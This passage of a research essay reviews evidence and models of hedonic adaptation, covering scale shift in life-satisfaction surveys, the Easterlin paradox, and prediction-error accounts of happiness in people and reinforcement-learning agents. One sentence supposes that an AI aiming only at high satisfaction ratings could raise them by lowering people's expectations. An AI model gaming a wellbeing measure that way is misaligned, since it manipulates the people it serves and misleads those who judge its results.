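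Caspar Kaiser, who reviewed *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* for The Unjournal, called it a major innovation but thought it needed more diverse and reliable samples. The bigger problem for adaptation is that visual questions would miss the kind of scale shift that matters here. Ruth's idea of a perfect life could rise greatly without changing how she rates a grey circle. Vignettes about homes and incomes might detect the shift, but people may fill in missing details from their own lives, so a rich reader and a poor one may imagine quite different kitchens in the same home.

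Benjamin and colleagues repeated their questions after a median of seven weeks. Nearly 90% of the differences in how much of the scale people used were lasting, compared with about half of the differences in how high they answered. Researchers who follow the same people over time already remove lasting differences in how high people answer, but they cannot remove a change in scale use that coincides with the event they are studying. Benjamin and colleagues warn that such changes could be mistaken for hedonic adaptation.

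The philosopher Michael Plant is more optimistic. In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, he treats answering a survey as a cooperative conversation. Respondents want the researcher to understand their answers, so they look for the meaning of 10 that other people are most likely to choose. Game theorists call an option that people converge on without discussion a Schelling point. *The comparability of subjective scales*, which summarises the argument, describes the supporting evidence as "thin-ish". Plant (2024) again offers only a tentative defence in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*.

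Plant's argument is a good reason to expect two Londoners answering today to mean roughly the same thing by a 7. It is less convincing for people answering 50 years apart, because the obvious meaning of "the best possible life" may change with what is possible. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) conducted long interviews about how people arrive at their answers. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, they reject the simple assumption that ratings are comparable between people and over time.

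### The Easterlin paradox

Scale shift could matter most for a puzzle that Easterlin raised in 1974. At any one time, average satisfaction ratings are higher among richer people and in richer countries. Yet as a country grows richer over several decades, its average rating often hardly rises. American income per person almost tripled between 1959 and 2008, but Prati and Senik find no clear trend in the ratings within any of the three survey series that cover those years.

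There are three main explanations for why reported happiness may not rise as people get richer. Easterlin favoured the first, that people adapt to higher incomes. The second is that people compare themselves with others, so growth that enriches everyone moves nobody ahead of their neighbours. The third is scale shift, meaning that people start using the happiness scale differently. All three could be partly true, but they have very different implications for a superintelligence that makes everyone richer. If scale shift is the whole explanation, the gains in happiness are real and lasting but don't show up in surveys.

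The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) dispute the paradox, arguing that satisfaction rises with national income by about as much as the differences between rich and poor would suggest, and that changes in survey questions had hidden the rise in some countries, notably Japan. Defenders of the paradox reply that many of the data series showing a rise cover short periods and may capture only an economic recovery. Clark and Senik (2010), in *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, say the dispute is essentially about whether the link between growth and happiness is "too small to matter".

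The expected effect is small. Kaiser and Prati put the usual estimate at about 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of income. Doubling a person's income should then add about 0.3 points, and tripling it about 0.44. So even if Stevenson and Wolfers were right, half a century of American growth should have raised ratings by less than half a point. The American average rose by 0.7 points between 1959 and 2008, but it jumped by half a point between 2005 and 2006, when the figures switch to a different survey. It is therefore unclear from these data whether the expected gain took place.

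Prati and Senik corrected the American ratings for scale shift in two ways. If the whole scale had moved, satisfaction roughly doubled between 1959 and 2008. If only the top had moved, the average American in 2008 would have rated their life 17.2 on the 1959 scale, which stopped at 10. Prati and Senik do not take these figures literally, because both depend on the assumption that nobody adapts at all. They think the truth probably lies between the corrected and uncorrected series.

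The increase does seem far too large. If the whole scale moved, average satisfaction rose by about 6 points, more than ten times what the growth in income would predict. Health, education and civil rights also improved, and richer people may use stricter scales than poorer people, which would make the estimate of 0.4 too low. But a modest memory error would be enough to produce the same result. After deducting 0.12 points for faulty memory, the scale appears to move by about 0.6 points every five years. If people understate their satisfaction of five years ago by about 0.74 points, the whole shift disappears. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 points and still found an increase, but a two-week test can't rule out an error of 0.74.

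Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, used a method that does not depend on memory. If each point on the scale has come to cover more happiness, an event that hurts as much as ever should lower ratings by less. Using about 650,000 observations from the German panel, he tracked how the immediate effects of five events changed between the early 1990s and the early 2020s. The average effect shrank by about 35%. The drop after one of these events, becoming unemployed, roughly halved, from 0.6 points to 0.3.

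If nothing else changed, a German who gave a 7 in the late 2010s would have given about an 11 in the early 1990s. But the effects of separation and bereavement did not shrink, and a stretched scale should shrink every effect. The estimate for bereavement is very imprecise, so the lack of shrinkage could be chance. Unemployment may also really have become less painful. Harrison expected rising incomes to explain the stretching, but the effects shrank just as much when he accounted for income, so if the scale has stretched, the reason is unknown. His method also can't detect a shift of the whole scale, and he calculates that a downward shift of about 4 points would mean German happiness had not changed.

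*The Great Happiness Moderation* (Clark, Flèche and Senik, 2012) found that in most countries with growing incomes, fewer people now give very low or very high ratings, while the average stays flat. Stretching might also explain this pattern, since a stretched scale would squeeze people's answers together, but a welfare state that protects people from the worst misfortunes would do the same.

In 2026 researchers still disagreed, even about which countries show the paradox. Harrison includes China, while Prati and Senik treat it as an exception, perhaps because the answer depends on the starting year. Prati and Senik also accept that no one can currently measure how much of the flat trend comes from adaptation and how much from scale shift. The flat averages are therefore weak evidence for the hedonic treadmill. They fit complete adaptation, but they also fit a small real gain that the surveys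 missed or a larger one that scale shift concealed.

### How much of the fading scale shift could explain

Stretching of the scale matters less for the fading found in trials and panel studies, because these compare people interviewed in the same years. Harrison's result implies that the German scale stretched by about 1.5% a year, and Prati and Senik estimate 1.9% a year for France. If everyone's scale stretches at that rate, the gap between people with and without new houses will shrink by only about 1% in eight months. General stretching can't explain why the gain in life satisfaction in the TECHO housing trial was 60% smaller among families who had owned their houses for eight months longer.

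The new houses could have changed how the winners used the scale. A family that now lives under a sound roof may reserve "very satisfied" for a home with plumbing. Nobody asked the winners to rate their old homes again, or asked winners and losers to rate the same pictures, so scale shift could in principle explain all of the fading. Scale shift is a less likely explanation for the results of the American cash trial, where the early relief from stress and distress also vanished. Questions about distress usually ask how often someone has felt nervous or hopeless, so a new idea of the best possible life is less likely to affect the answers.

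A similar comparison is possible for life events. Clark and Georgellis (2010), in *Back to Baseline in Britain*, found that Britons, like Germans, adapted to most family events but not to unemployment. The pattern was very similar for life satisfaction and the General Health Questionnaire. If people had only become stricter about what counts as a satisfying life, the questionnaire should still have shown lasting effects. This evidence isn't decisive, because the questionnaire asks people to compare themselves with their usual selves, and what is usual can change too. But together with Kaiser's finding that corrections seldom overturn results, it suggests that scale shift explains a minority of the fading after life events.

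If people rate their lives by a lower standard after a misfortune, they recover less than their ratings suggest. Oswald and Powdthavee's estimate of how much well-being people regain after becoming disabled would then be too high. An AI that aimed only at high ratings could raise them in the same way, by lowering people's expectations.

A migration lottery in New Zealand shows how hard it is to separate adaptation from a change in how people use the scale, even in a randomised comparison. Prati and Senik report that successful applicants earned much more than unsuccessful ones and rated their lives higher than they remembered them being before the move, but did not rate their well-being higher than the unsuccessful applicants did. Steven Stillman and his colleagues, who ran the study, attributed this to the migrants using the scale differently. The migrants could equally have adapted and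 judged their old lives by their new standards.

Better surveys could rule out some explanations. Prati and Senik recommend asking people how satisfied they are now, how satisfied they were a year ago and, at least once, how satisfied they were two weeks ago. A housing trial could put these questions to both winners and losers, so that any shared memory error would cancel out. Interviewers could also show both groups photographs of the same houses. If the winners rated a dirt-floored shack lower than the losers did, the winners' standards would have risen, though this alone would not show whether higher standards had reduced their pleasure or only changed their answers.

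To tell the two apart, researchers need measures that depend less on the rating scale, such as how many hours of the previous day someone felt worried or calm, or how well they slept. An hour is the same length before and after a move, although people can still change their minds about what counts as worry. If winners' satisfaction ratings fell back while their days stayed calmer, the likelier cause would be a change in how they used the scale or a higher standard of judgement. If the calm faded too, they would probably have adapted.

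## Why would a mind get used to good things?

Surveys and trials can show that people's pleasure in a new house fades, but they don't explain why. This seems odd, since a creature that stayed delighted with every improvement would enjoy life more. Economists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have proposed that feelings help a creature choose and learn, and that they may do this better by responding to change than by responding to how good things are.

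### A scale that moves with conditions

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) treat happiness as a tool for comparing possible actions. In their example, a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit goes wherever she expects to feel best about the harvest. If her feelings lead her to bigger harvests, she will probably have more surviving children, so natural selection favours feelings that separate good choices from bad ones.

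Suppose a forager chooses between fruit trees by how good she feels about each one. Her feelings can be only so intense, because her brain is finite, and she can't perceive very small differences between them. Say they run from 0 to 10, and she can't tell apart two options that differ by less than half a point. If a 10 stands for 1,000 fruits, two trees that yield 40 and 60 fruits rate 0.4 and 0.6, and she may well climb the worse one. If a 10 stands for 100 fruits, the same trees rate 4 and 6, and she chooses correctly. But in a richer valley, where the trees yield 840 and 860 fruits, both would be off the top of that scale, and she couldn't tell them apart. She needs a scale that adjusts to conditions, as a pupil adjusts to light.

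The argument depends on both limits. If her feelings could be as intense as necessary, a very steep fixed scale would let her tell any two trees apart. If she could perceive every difference in happiness, any scale that gave more happiness for more fruit would lead to the same choices.

In a 2005 draft of the paper, Rayo and Becker calculate the best scale within these limits. It allows only two feelings, a good one when the harvest reaches what she could expect from doing her best, and a bad one when it falls short. If intense feelings also harm the body, the best scale is a smoother curve, still steepest around the expected harvest.

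She also has to keep updating what she expects. Suppose the valley's fertility drifts at random, so that yesterday's harvest is the best forecast of today's. She then feels good when she gathers more than yesterday. Because she always does her best, her harvest changes from day to day only by luck, and she has as many good days in a rich valley as in a poor one. If the valley becomes twice as fertile and stays that way, she has one good day, and then her chance of a good day is the same as before.

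Comparison with other people has a similar use, because neighbours' harvests show a gatherer how much of her own was due to the weather. Suppose she and her neighbours have each gathered 10 baskets a day, and the neighbours start gathering 15. Her standard that day is 15, which is her own 10 from the day before plus the neighbours' increase of 5, so her 10 baskets feel like a failure. The next day the neighbours gather 15 again, so the increase is zero and her standard returns to 10. In this model, people get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own.

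She doesn't need to know that her standard moves. If she knew that a big harvest today would make tomorrow's disappointing, she might hold back. Rayo and Becker think she may not know this, which fits evidence that people underestimate how much they will adapt. The economists Robson and Samuelson discuss the same error, which people also make when they imagine living in California.

This theory allows lasting gains, though it is often taken to imply a complete treadmill. Rayo and Becker's standard can be a weighted sum of past harvests, and people adapt fully to a permanent change only if the weights sum to one. If they sum to 0.8, a permanent gain of 10 baskets eventually raises the standard by only 8, so she keeps beating it by 2. Such weights would be best where good times usually faded, and people who inherited them would adapt only partly to a lasting improvement.

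The theory also doesn't determine the average level of happiness. Rayo and Becker's results hold wherever the top and bottom of the scale lie, as long as both are finite. A mind whose feelings ranged from contentment to ecstasy would choose just as well as one whose feelings ranged from agony to mild relief, and both would adapt. If adaptation evolved for this reason, the theory explains why people return towards their usual level, but not why that level is cheerful for one person and gloomy for another.

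All of this shows that adaptation would have been useful to hunter-gatherers, but not that it evolved for this purpose. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest another purpose, protecting people from the effects of extreme emotions. Rayo and Becker say that their own account matters only to the extent that people still have the traits that suited their ancestors.

### Surprise and how it fades

Theories of learning give a second reason for good feelings to fade. A prediction error is the difference between what someone received and what they expected. If $V_t$ is the expected reward on day $t$ and $r_t$ the actual one, then

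$$\delta_t = r_t - V_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{t+1} = V_t + a\,\delta_t$$

where $\delta_t$ is the prediction error and $a$, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate, the share of the gap that the person closes each day.

Suppose a man expects 5 but receives 8 every day, and his learning rate is one half. On the first day the surprise is 3, so he raises his expectation to 6.5. The surprise is 1.5 on the second day and 0.75 on the third. After a week it is almost zero, although he still receives 8.

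The arithmetic is the same as in Frederick and Loewenstein's model of Ruth's flat, but here the fading has a purpose. Each surprise corrects his forecast, so if the surprise never faded, he would not be learning. His total surprise from the change is 3 divided by his learning rate of one half, or 6. Someone with a learning rate of one tenth would get 30, spread over many weeks. The surprise runs out for both of them unless the rewards keep rising.

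Some nerve cells in the midbrain respond to prediction errors. They release dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, and they fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. If people's feelings followed the same signal, they would get used to good things simply by learning to expect them.

### How people feel during a gambling game

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested whether they do. They put 26 people in a brain scanner and gave each £20. In each of 150 rounds, people chose between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three rounds they answered "How happy are you at this moment?" by moving a cursor along a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

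People won £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end than at the beginning. Their average rating went from 60 to 54, a difference that could easily be chance. Their happiness moved up and down a great deal in between, and this equation described the movement:

$$H_t = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{t}\lambda^{\,t-j}\left(w_1\,CR_j + w_2\,EV_j + w_3\,RPE_j\right)$$

Here $CR_j$ is the certain amount, if the person took it in round $j$. If they gambled instead, $EV_j$ is the gamble's average value and $RPE_j$ is the prediction error, the outcome minus that average. The weights $w_1$ to $w_3$ set how much each term matters, and $w_0$ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count for less.

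The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a pound won five rounds ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound won just now. Prediction errors had more weight than expected values, so winning nothing felt bad when the alternative was winning £2 and good when the alternative was losing £2. Rutledge and colleagues repeated the study with 18,420 unpaid people playing a phone game, and all three weights were again positive. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), an independent, preregistered replication, mostly confirmed the original results.

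The equation includes rewards that were not surprising, although these results are often summarised as showing that happiness depends on surprise. The weights for standardised ratings were about 0.52 for certain amounts, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors. Someone who received a guaranteed pound in every round would therefore stay above their baseline as long as the payments continued. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that in a changing world people would update their estimates and adapt, producing a hedonic treadmill, but the odds in their game never changed.

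The flat happiness also doesn't show that people got used to having more money. Their total winnings grew, but they won about as much per round at the end as at the beginning. If people respond to recent wins and soon forget them, their happiness should stay roughly level whether or not expectations matter.

In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives many dopamine signals, rose with the same three quantities and predicted later happiness ratings. But Rutledge and colleagues found no significant evidence that the events affected the ratings through this activity.

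A later experiment separated surprise about winning from surprise about the size of the prize. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed the randomly varying number of points each car would earn them if it won, but people had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Their happiness tracked how unexpected each win or loss was, and the size of the prize had little additional effect. Blain and Rutledge conclude that feelings track what people need to learn about their surroundings.

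Part of this result may simply reflect that people like winning. An equation that counted only recent wins and losses fitted the ratings about as well as one that included expectations when the better car switched every 20 races, though it fitted worse when the better car stayed the same. Predictability also did not make people less happy, since their average rating was 55.0 in the stable version and 49.5 in the changing one. They chose the likelier winner in 81% of the stable races and 63% of the changing ones, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

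### Defining happiness as prediction error

In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) defined happiness in terms of surprise. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, where reward is just a number. Daswani and Leike asked what happiness would mean for such a program, setting aside whether it feels anything.

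One argument against equating happiness with reward is that adding the same amount to every reward doesn't affect which action is best. If the reward for each action rises by 100, the best action is still best by the same margin. An agent whose happiness was its reward would become much happier, even though nothing relevant to its choices had changed.

In their definition, an agent's happiness at time $t$ is

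$$H_t = r_t + \gamma\,\hat V(h_t) - \hat V(h_{t-1})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $h_t$ is everything the agent has experienced up to then. $\hat V$ is its estimate of all the reward still to come, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Happiness is therefore how much better things look now than they did a moment ago.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent expects 5 a day forever. Its estimate of the future is $5/(1-0.9)$, or 50. One day it receives 8. If it thinks this was a fluke, its happiness is $8 + 45 - 50 = 3$, the same surprise as in the earlier example. If it concludes that it will now receive 8 every day, its estimate rises to 80 and its happiness is $8 + 72 - 50 = 30$. Daswani and Leike call the 3 payout and the remaining 27 good news. The next day it receives 8 again, and its happiness is $8 + 72 - 80 = 0$.

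Daswani and Leike describe a passenger, Mary, who receives a free drink on a budget flight just before the crew announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive because the drink is better than she expected, but the "good news" term is negative because her future looks much worse, so overall she is unhappy.

They also prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. Happiness is $r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_t)$ minus $\hat V(h_{t-1})$. If the agent's estimate is correct, $\hat V(h_{t-1})$ equals the average of $r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_t)$ over everything that could happen next, so average happiness is zero, whatever the agent does and however good its world is.

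Luck and pessimism are the two remaining sources of happiness. If a fair die pays the number it shows, the average payment is 3.5. An agent that knows this is happy about a six and equally unhappy about a one, so its luck averages out. An agent that wrongly believes the average is 2 will be pleasantly surprised by an average of 1.5 per roll until it learns the true average. In a world without chance, pessimism is the only remaining source of happiness.

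An agent could stay pessimistic forever. If all rewards lie between 0 and 10 and it always values its future at −10, then with $\gamma$ at 0.9 its happiness is always its reward plus 1. But if its estimates never change, it has no reason to prefer one action to another. Daswani and Leike also describe a small world in which going through a door gives a reward of −1 once and then 2 at every step. A pessimistic agent never tries the door and stays at zero, while an optimistic one is unhappy for one step and then happy until it has learned what to expect.

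The proof is valid, but it applies to terrible worlds as well as wonderful ones. It implies that an agent in constant pain that it fully expects is as happy on average as one in constant pleasure, which is hard to accept when applied to people. Daswani and Leike distinguish pleasure from happiness, so they could reply that the second agent has more pleasure. But a person who wants a good life presumably wants pleasure too, and the proof gives no reason not to provide it.

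They tested the definition on the phone game, using 17,658 players whose happiness ratings varied. The table shows the average correlation between those ratings and each account's predictions.

| Account of happiness | Average correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Daswani and Leike's definition | 0.56 |
| The same, with losses counting for more than gains | 0.60 |
| Rutledge and colleagues' equation | 0.60 |
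| Recent rewards only, with no expectations | 0.59 |

Daswani and Leike call this result inconclusive. The average reward in the game was close to zero, so a player's surprise was usually almost equal to the reward, and the surprise and reward accounts made nearly the same predictions. Their definition's slightly lower score is less damaging because it had no weights to adjust, while Rutledge and colleagues had fitted their weights to human data. But the data gave no reason to prefer surprise to plain reward.

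Daswani and Leike also concede that their definition does not explain why people have different baselines. If everyone who knows their world averages zero happiness, lasting differences in temperament need another cause. They suggest that people's brain chemistry may differ, or that people may learn to attach the word "happy" to different levels of feeling, which would be a kind of scale shift. Rutledge's equation gives each person a baseline $w_0$, which describes the difference without explaining it. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* uses the same equation and treats $w_0$ as a set point.

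A simulation can at least show why people feel good more often than bad. Rusk (2022), in *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the 'How' and 'Why' of Wellbeing*, built a simple model in which prediction errors, or surprises, drive emotion. The model reproduced adaptation, and its pleasant emotions were more frequent but weaker than its unpleasant ones. Surprises can still average zero with this pattern, for example when nine pleasures of 1 accompany one misfortune of −9.

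### Agents that are never content

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether expectations and aspirations help an agent to learn. They gave simulated agents an internal signal made of three parts:

$$f = w_1\,r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

The first part is the outcome $r$. The second is the outcome minus $Q$, the agent's estimate of what the action is worth, and the third is the outcome minus an aspiration level $\rho$. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the outcome is 8. With an estimate of 7 and an aspiration of 10, the signal is $8 + 1 - 2 = 7$. If the estimate later rises to 8 and the aspiration to 12, the same outcome gives $8 + 0 - 4 = 4$.

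The agents moved around a grid where food earned them 1 point and poison lost them 1. Dubey and colleagues judged them only by their points, and searched for the weights and aspirations that produced the most. The table shows the best average scores on a small grid, first when the food stayed in place for 2,500 steps, and then when it moved every 1,250 steps during a run of 5,000.

| What the agent's signal depended on | Food stays put | Food moves |
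|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1,322 | 840 |
| Outcome minus expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Outcome minus aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Aspirations helped because they made empty squares unpleasant. An agent that aspired to 0.9 received a negative signal on every square without food, so it moved on to squares it hadn't tried. An agent that responded only to outcomes had no reason to prefer a new empty square to an old one, and wandered at random until it found the food. By the time the food moved, the outcome-only agent valued the old spot so highly that it stayed there long afterward. Agents with expectations or aspirations valued the spot less and received a more negative signal when it was empty, so they left sooner.

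High aspirations could also do harm. On a larger grid, each meal sent the agent to another part of the grid to start searching again. Agents with aspirations but no expectations came to rate the empty squares so badly that some began to avoid the food, because eating it would send them back among them. Expectations corrected this because an agent that expected an awful square and found an empty one received a positive surprise, which stopped its estimates from sinking further.

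In other experiments, the agents chose among ten slot machines. When the machines paid almost the same, agents with aspirations earned no more than agents without them and received lower signals throughout. When the payments kept changing, the best agent raised its aspiration at every step. It earned about 34,600 points, compared with 32,200 for an agent that responded only to outcomes, but its signal kept falling.

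Dubey and colleagues treat the internal signal as the agent's happiness and conclude that the best performers tend to be moderately unhappy. Agents with very low aspirations were happy but failed. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 would receive a positive signal on every empty square, so it would probably never find the food.

The zero point of the signals is arbitrary, however, so the agents that learned faster were not unhappy in any absolute sense. If the researchers added 1 to every signal an agent received and raised all its initial estimates to match, it would make the same moves, but most of its signals would be positive. This is Daswani and Leike's point about constants again. The direction of change doesn't depend on the zero point, so the signal of the agent whose aspirations kept rising would still fall. The results therefore show that a useful signal may have to fall as standards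 rise, but they don't show that a successful mind must feel bad.

Dubey and colleagues list further limits. They set each agent's aspirations themselves, the agents could not compare themselves with one another, and simple grids may be a poor guide to real life. They also chose the weights to maximise food, so they did not search for a signal that would make an agent both successful and content. They suggest that an agent able to control its own happiness might keep it high once it was doing well enough. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) later extended their signal by subtracting a term for pain.

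### Choosing what to pursue

Dubey's agents all wanted food because the researchers had decided that food was worth a point. People also choose their goals. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent could choose the goal that promises the most positive surprise, which he calls expected prediction error. It is the sum of all the prediction errors an agent can expect on the way to a goal, with later ones counting for less. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

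$$U = V - \hat V$$

where $V$ is what the goal is really worth to the agent and $\hat V$ is the agent's current estimate. If a goal is worth 10 and the agent's estimate is 4, the expected prediction error is 6. Once the agent has mastered the goal, its estimate is 10 and the expected prediction error is zero, so it looks for something else. An agent that simply maximised reward would go back to the end of the same maze for ever.

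This is an account of why interest in a goal ends, and Gershman connects it with hedonic adaptation. He also gives a version that keeps some of the plain value, with a weight $m$ between 0 and 1:

$$m\,V + (1-m)\,U$$

With $m$ at 0.3, the attractiveness of the goal in the example starts at $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 6 = 7.2$ and falls to 3 after the agent has mastered it. The remaining 3 is the part of the appeal that learning does not remove, and it resembles the constant $C$ in Frederick and Loewenstein's model.

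Gershman cites children's play as evidence that people choose goals in roughly this way. When an adult asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil, they mostly took one they could easily reach, but when the adult invited them to play, they tended to jump for the high ones. He suggests that harder goals teach children more about what they can do. He admits that he has not yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm and that researchers still have to test whether it predicts people's choices.

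His case for the link to adaptation is weaker. One of his three examples is that lottery winners are generally no happier than other people, but the larger Swedish study found a lasting gain in life satisfaction. A model that predicted complete adaptation to wealth would contradict the best evidence, although the version with $m$ above zero allows for a lasting gain. The model is also about which goals an agent pursues, and someone may lose interest in a finished goal and still be glad to have reached it.

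### From the models to people's lives

In the gambling game, a reward stopped affecting happiness after about ten rounds, within minutes. Widowed Germans took about eight years to come close to their earlier satisfaction. Both changes could involve prediction errors with very different learning rates, but the gambling experiments give no evidence of this, and people learn most facts about their circumstances quickly. Two years after moving in, the families in the TECHO trial were still more satisfied with their lives than the families who had lost the draw. Surprise can't explain this remaining gain, because the families who moved surely knew by then that their roofs kept out the rain.

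Disability is a harder case for these models. Someone who has used a wheelchair for seven years is no longer surprised to need it. If happiness were only prediction error, their average happiness should have returned to normal long before, but people with severe disabilities in the German panel recovered very little. Dubey's signal can account for this through its third part, because a person may go on comparing life with the plans they had before they became disabled. It can also account for the Swedish winners through its first part, the outcome itself. But with adjustable weights and an aspiration level that can change, the signal can fit fast, slow or no adaptation. It therefore explains these cases only if researchers can measure people's aspirations separately.

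Participants also reported how they felt during the experiments. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that life satisfaction might be related to momentary happiness added up over a long time. Some changes in circumstances do raise life satisfaction for long, which could not happen if it depended only on this sum and momentary happiness always returned to a fixed baseline. Either lasting circumstances can move the baseline, or people judge their lives partly by things other than how they feel. In the same study, activity in the right anterior insula, another brain region, rose with momentary happiness but showed no relationship to life satisfaction.

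The boldest step in all these models is equating happiness with a learning signal. Dubey and colleagues describe this as an assumption and say that their model blurs the difference between liking and wanting. Dopamine may be more closely related to wanting, in which case a fading signal would mean that someone no longer feels drawn to a thing, although they might enjoy it as much as ever. The evidence from drug studies is mixed. Rutledge and colleagues cite a trial in which a drug that raises dopamine did not improve healthy volunteers' general mood, while Blain and Rutledge describe one in which such a drug made people happier about small rewards.

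Surprise doesn't always feel good. According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, studies of perception suggest that people feel better when they correctly predict what they are about to see or hear. A positive surprise in a gambling game is always good news because the rewards are good in themselves, but an unexpected sound may not be. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) describes another account, in which people feel good when their prediction errors shrink faster than they expected. On that view, someone getting to know a new neighbourhood could keep enjoying it while there was more to learn, even if the neighbourhood itself didn't improve.

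## What slows down adaptation?

If good feelings fade because people learn what to expect, they should fade more slowly when people still have something to find out. Psychologists have tested this idea along with simpler ones, such as taking a break from a pleasure. Most of their experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks, so the results are better evidence about massages and chocolate than about a new home.

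### Explaining an event

In *Explaining away*, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) propose that people pay attention to events that matter to them and that they can't yet explain. They react emotionally and look for an explanation. Once they have one, they adapt, thinking about the event less and feeling less about it. A woman who wins an essay prize may spend days wondering what the judges liked. Once she learns that they wanted an essay about rivers, she stops wondering and the prize excites her less.

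This resembles prediction-error models, in which a reward stops producing surprise once people expect it. But the prize-winner knows exactly what she received and still wonders why she received it. Psychologists already knew that people recover sooner from misfortunes they understand. Wilson and Gilbert's new prediction was that understanding also weakens the pleasure of good events, so uncertainty should prolong it. They call this the pleasure paradox, because people want both to understand the world and to keep feeling good.

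Wilson, Gilbert and two colleagues had tested the idea in 2005. In one experiment, a stranger in a library gave people a card with a dollar coin attached and walked away. Every card said it came from a "Smile Society" that liked to promote random acts of kindness. Some cards put this under the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?", which added no information but made the gift seem easier to explain. About five minutes later, people whose cards lacked the questions were in a better mood. When the researchers described the two cards to other people, most expected to prefer the one with the questions.

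The evidence involves a dollar and five minutes, which is very different from a lasting improvement in someone's life. Uncertainty presumably helps only when people are sure that the event is good, since an unexplained letter from the tax office is not pleasant. The theory is about events, so it applies less well to conditions that continue, such as a severe disability.

### The hedonic adaptation prevention model

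*The Challenge of Staying Happier* (Sheldon and Lyubomirsky, 2012) models how people lose the benefit of a good change and how they might keep it. Ruth's move is a single change, but it goes on producing small pleasant events, such as breakfast in the garden or a chat over the fence. In the model, her gain can shrink because these events become rarer or she stops noticing them, so that she has fewer good feelings. It can also shrink while the events continue as before, if she comes to see them as normal and wants more. Their example of this is Michael Jackson, who reportedly said that he would not be satisfied unless the successor to *Thriller*, the best-selling album ever, sold twice as many copies.

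The model has two remedies, variety and appreciation. If the garden brings something different every month, Ruth should have more good feelings about it, those feelings should do more for her overall well-being, and a bigger garden should tempt her less. Appreciation means being glad the change happened and remembering that it might not have. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky expected appreciation to keep her aspirations down.

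In a test of the model, 481 students filled out three questionnaires about six weeks apart. In the second, they described the best change in their lives since the first. One had gone back to church, and another had left a cafeteria job for one in a coffee shop. They rated how often they noticed the change, how good they felt about it, how varied its effects were, how much they still appreciated it and whether they wanted more from it. In the third, they rated the same change again.

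On a scale from 1 to 5, students' good feelings about the change had fallen from 3.98 to 3.56 and their appreciation from 4.12 to 3.51, while their wish for more had barely risen. In the last questionnaire, students who still noticed the change felt better about it (a correlation of 0.46) but also wanted more from it (0.23). Good feelings went with higher well-being (0.27) and wanting more with lower well-being (−0.21), so noticing the change had little overall connection with well-being (0.10).

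The next table shows how variety and appreciation changed each link in the model. A positive number means the link was stronger among students who reported more variety or appreciation.

| Link | Variety | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|
| From noticing the change to good feelings | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| From noticing the change to wanting more | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| From good feelings to well-being | 0.09 | 0.14 |

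The model had predicted an effect of variety in the first row, but the figures there were not statistically significant. Variety was instead directly associated with better feelings, regardless of how often students noticed the change. The effect of appreciation in the last row was significant, but Sheldon and Lyubomirsky had not predicted it. They suggest that people who appreciate a change may give it more weight when they judge their lives.

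It is hard to say how much of this is cause and effect. Nobody assigned students to have varied experiences, and those who felt good about a change for other reasons may have gone on finding new sides to it. Appreciation correlated at 0.70 with good feelings in the last questionnaire, so the two questions may have measured almost the same thing. The students also had almost no average gain in well-being to lose, scoring 4.83 before the change and 4.84 after it. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky attribute the lack of gain to bad events they did not measure, such as increasing schoolwork.

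Sheldon, Boehm and Lyubomirsky (2013), in *Variety is the Spice of Happiness*, have better evidence of causation. They randomly assigned people to vary their acts of kindness or repeat the same ones every week for ten weeks, and those who varied them kept more of the resulting happiness. But it is unclear how much happiness acts of kindness produce. Scientific American's *Here's the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny* describes a more recent experiment in which being kind to others for four weeks made no difference to well-being. The researchers had preregistered it, publishing their plan of analysis before they began.

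### Breaks and abstention

Enjoyment can also fade within minutes, as it does with a song on repeat. In *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, Galak and Redden (2018) reviewed research on this fading and sorted its causes into three classes: feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflections on their own behaviour. Someone eating her tenth biscuit may be full, may barely taste it, or may be thinking about how many she has eaten. According to *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline*, enjoyment drops quickly at the start for some people, falls steadily for others, and stays level for still others.

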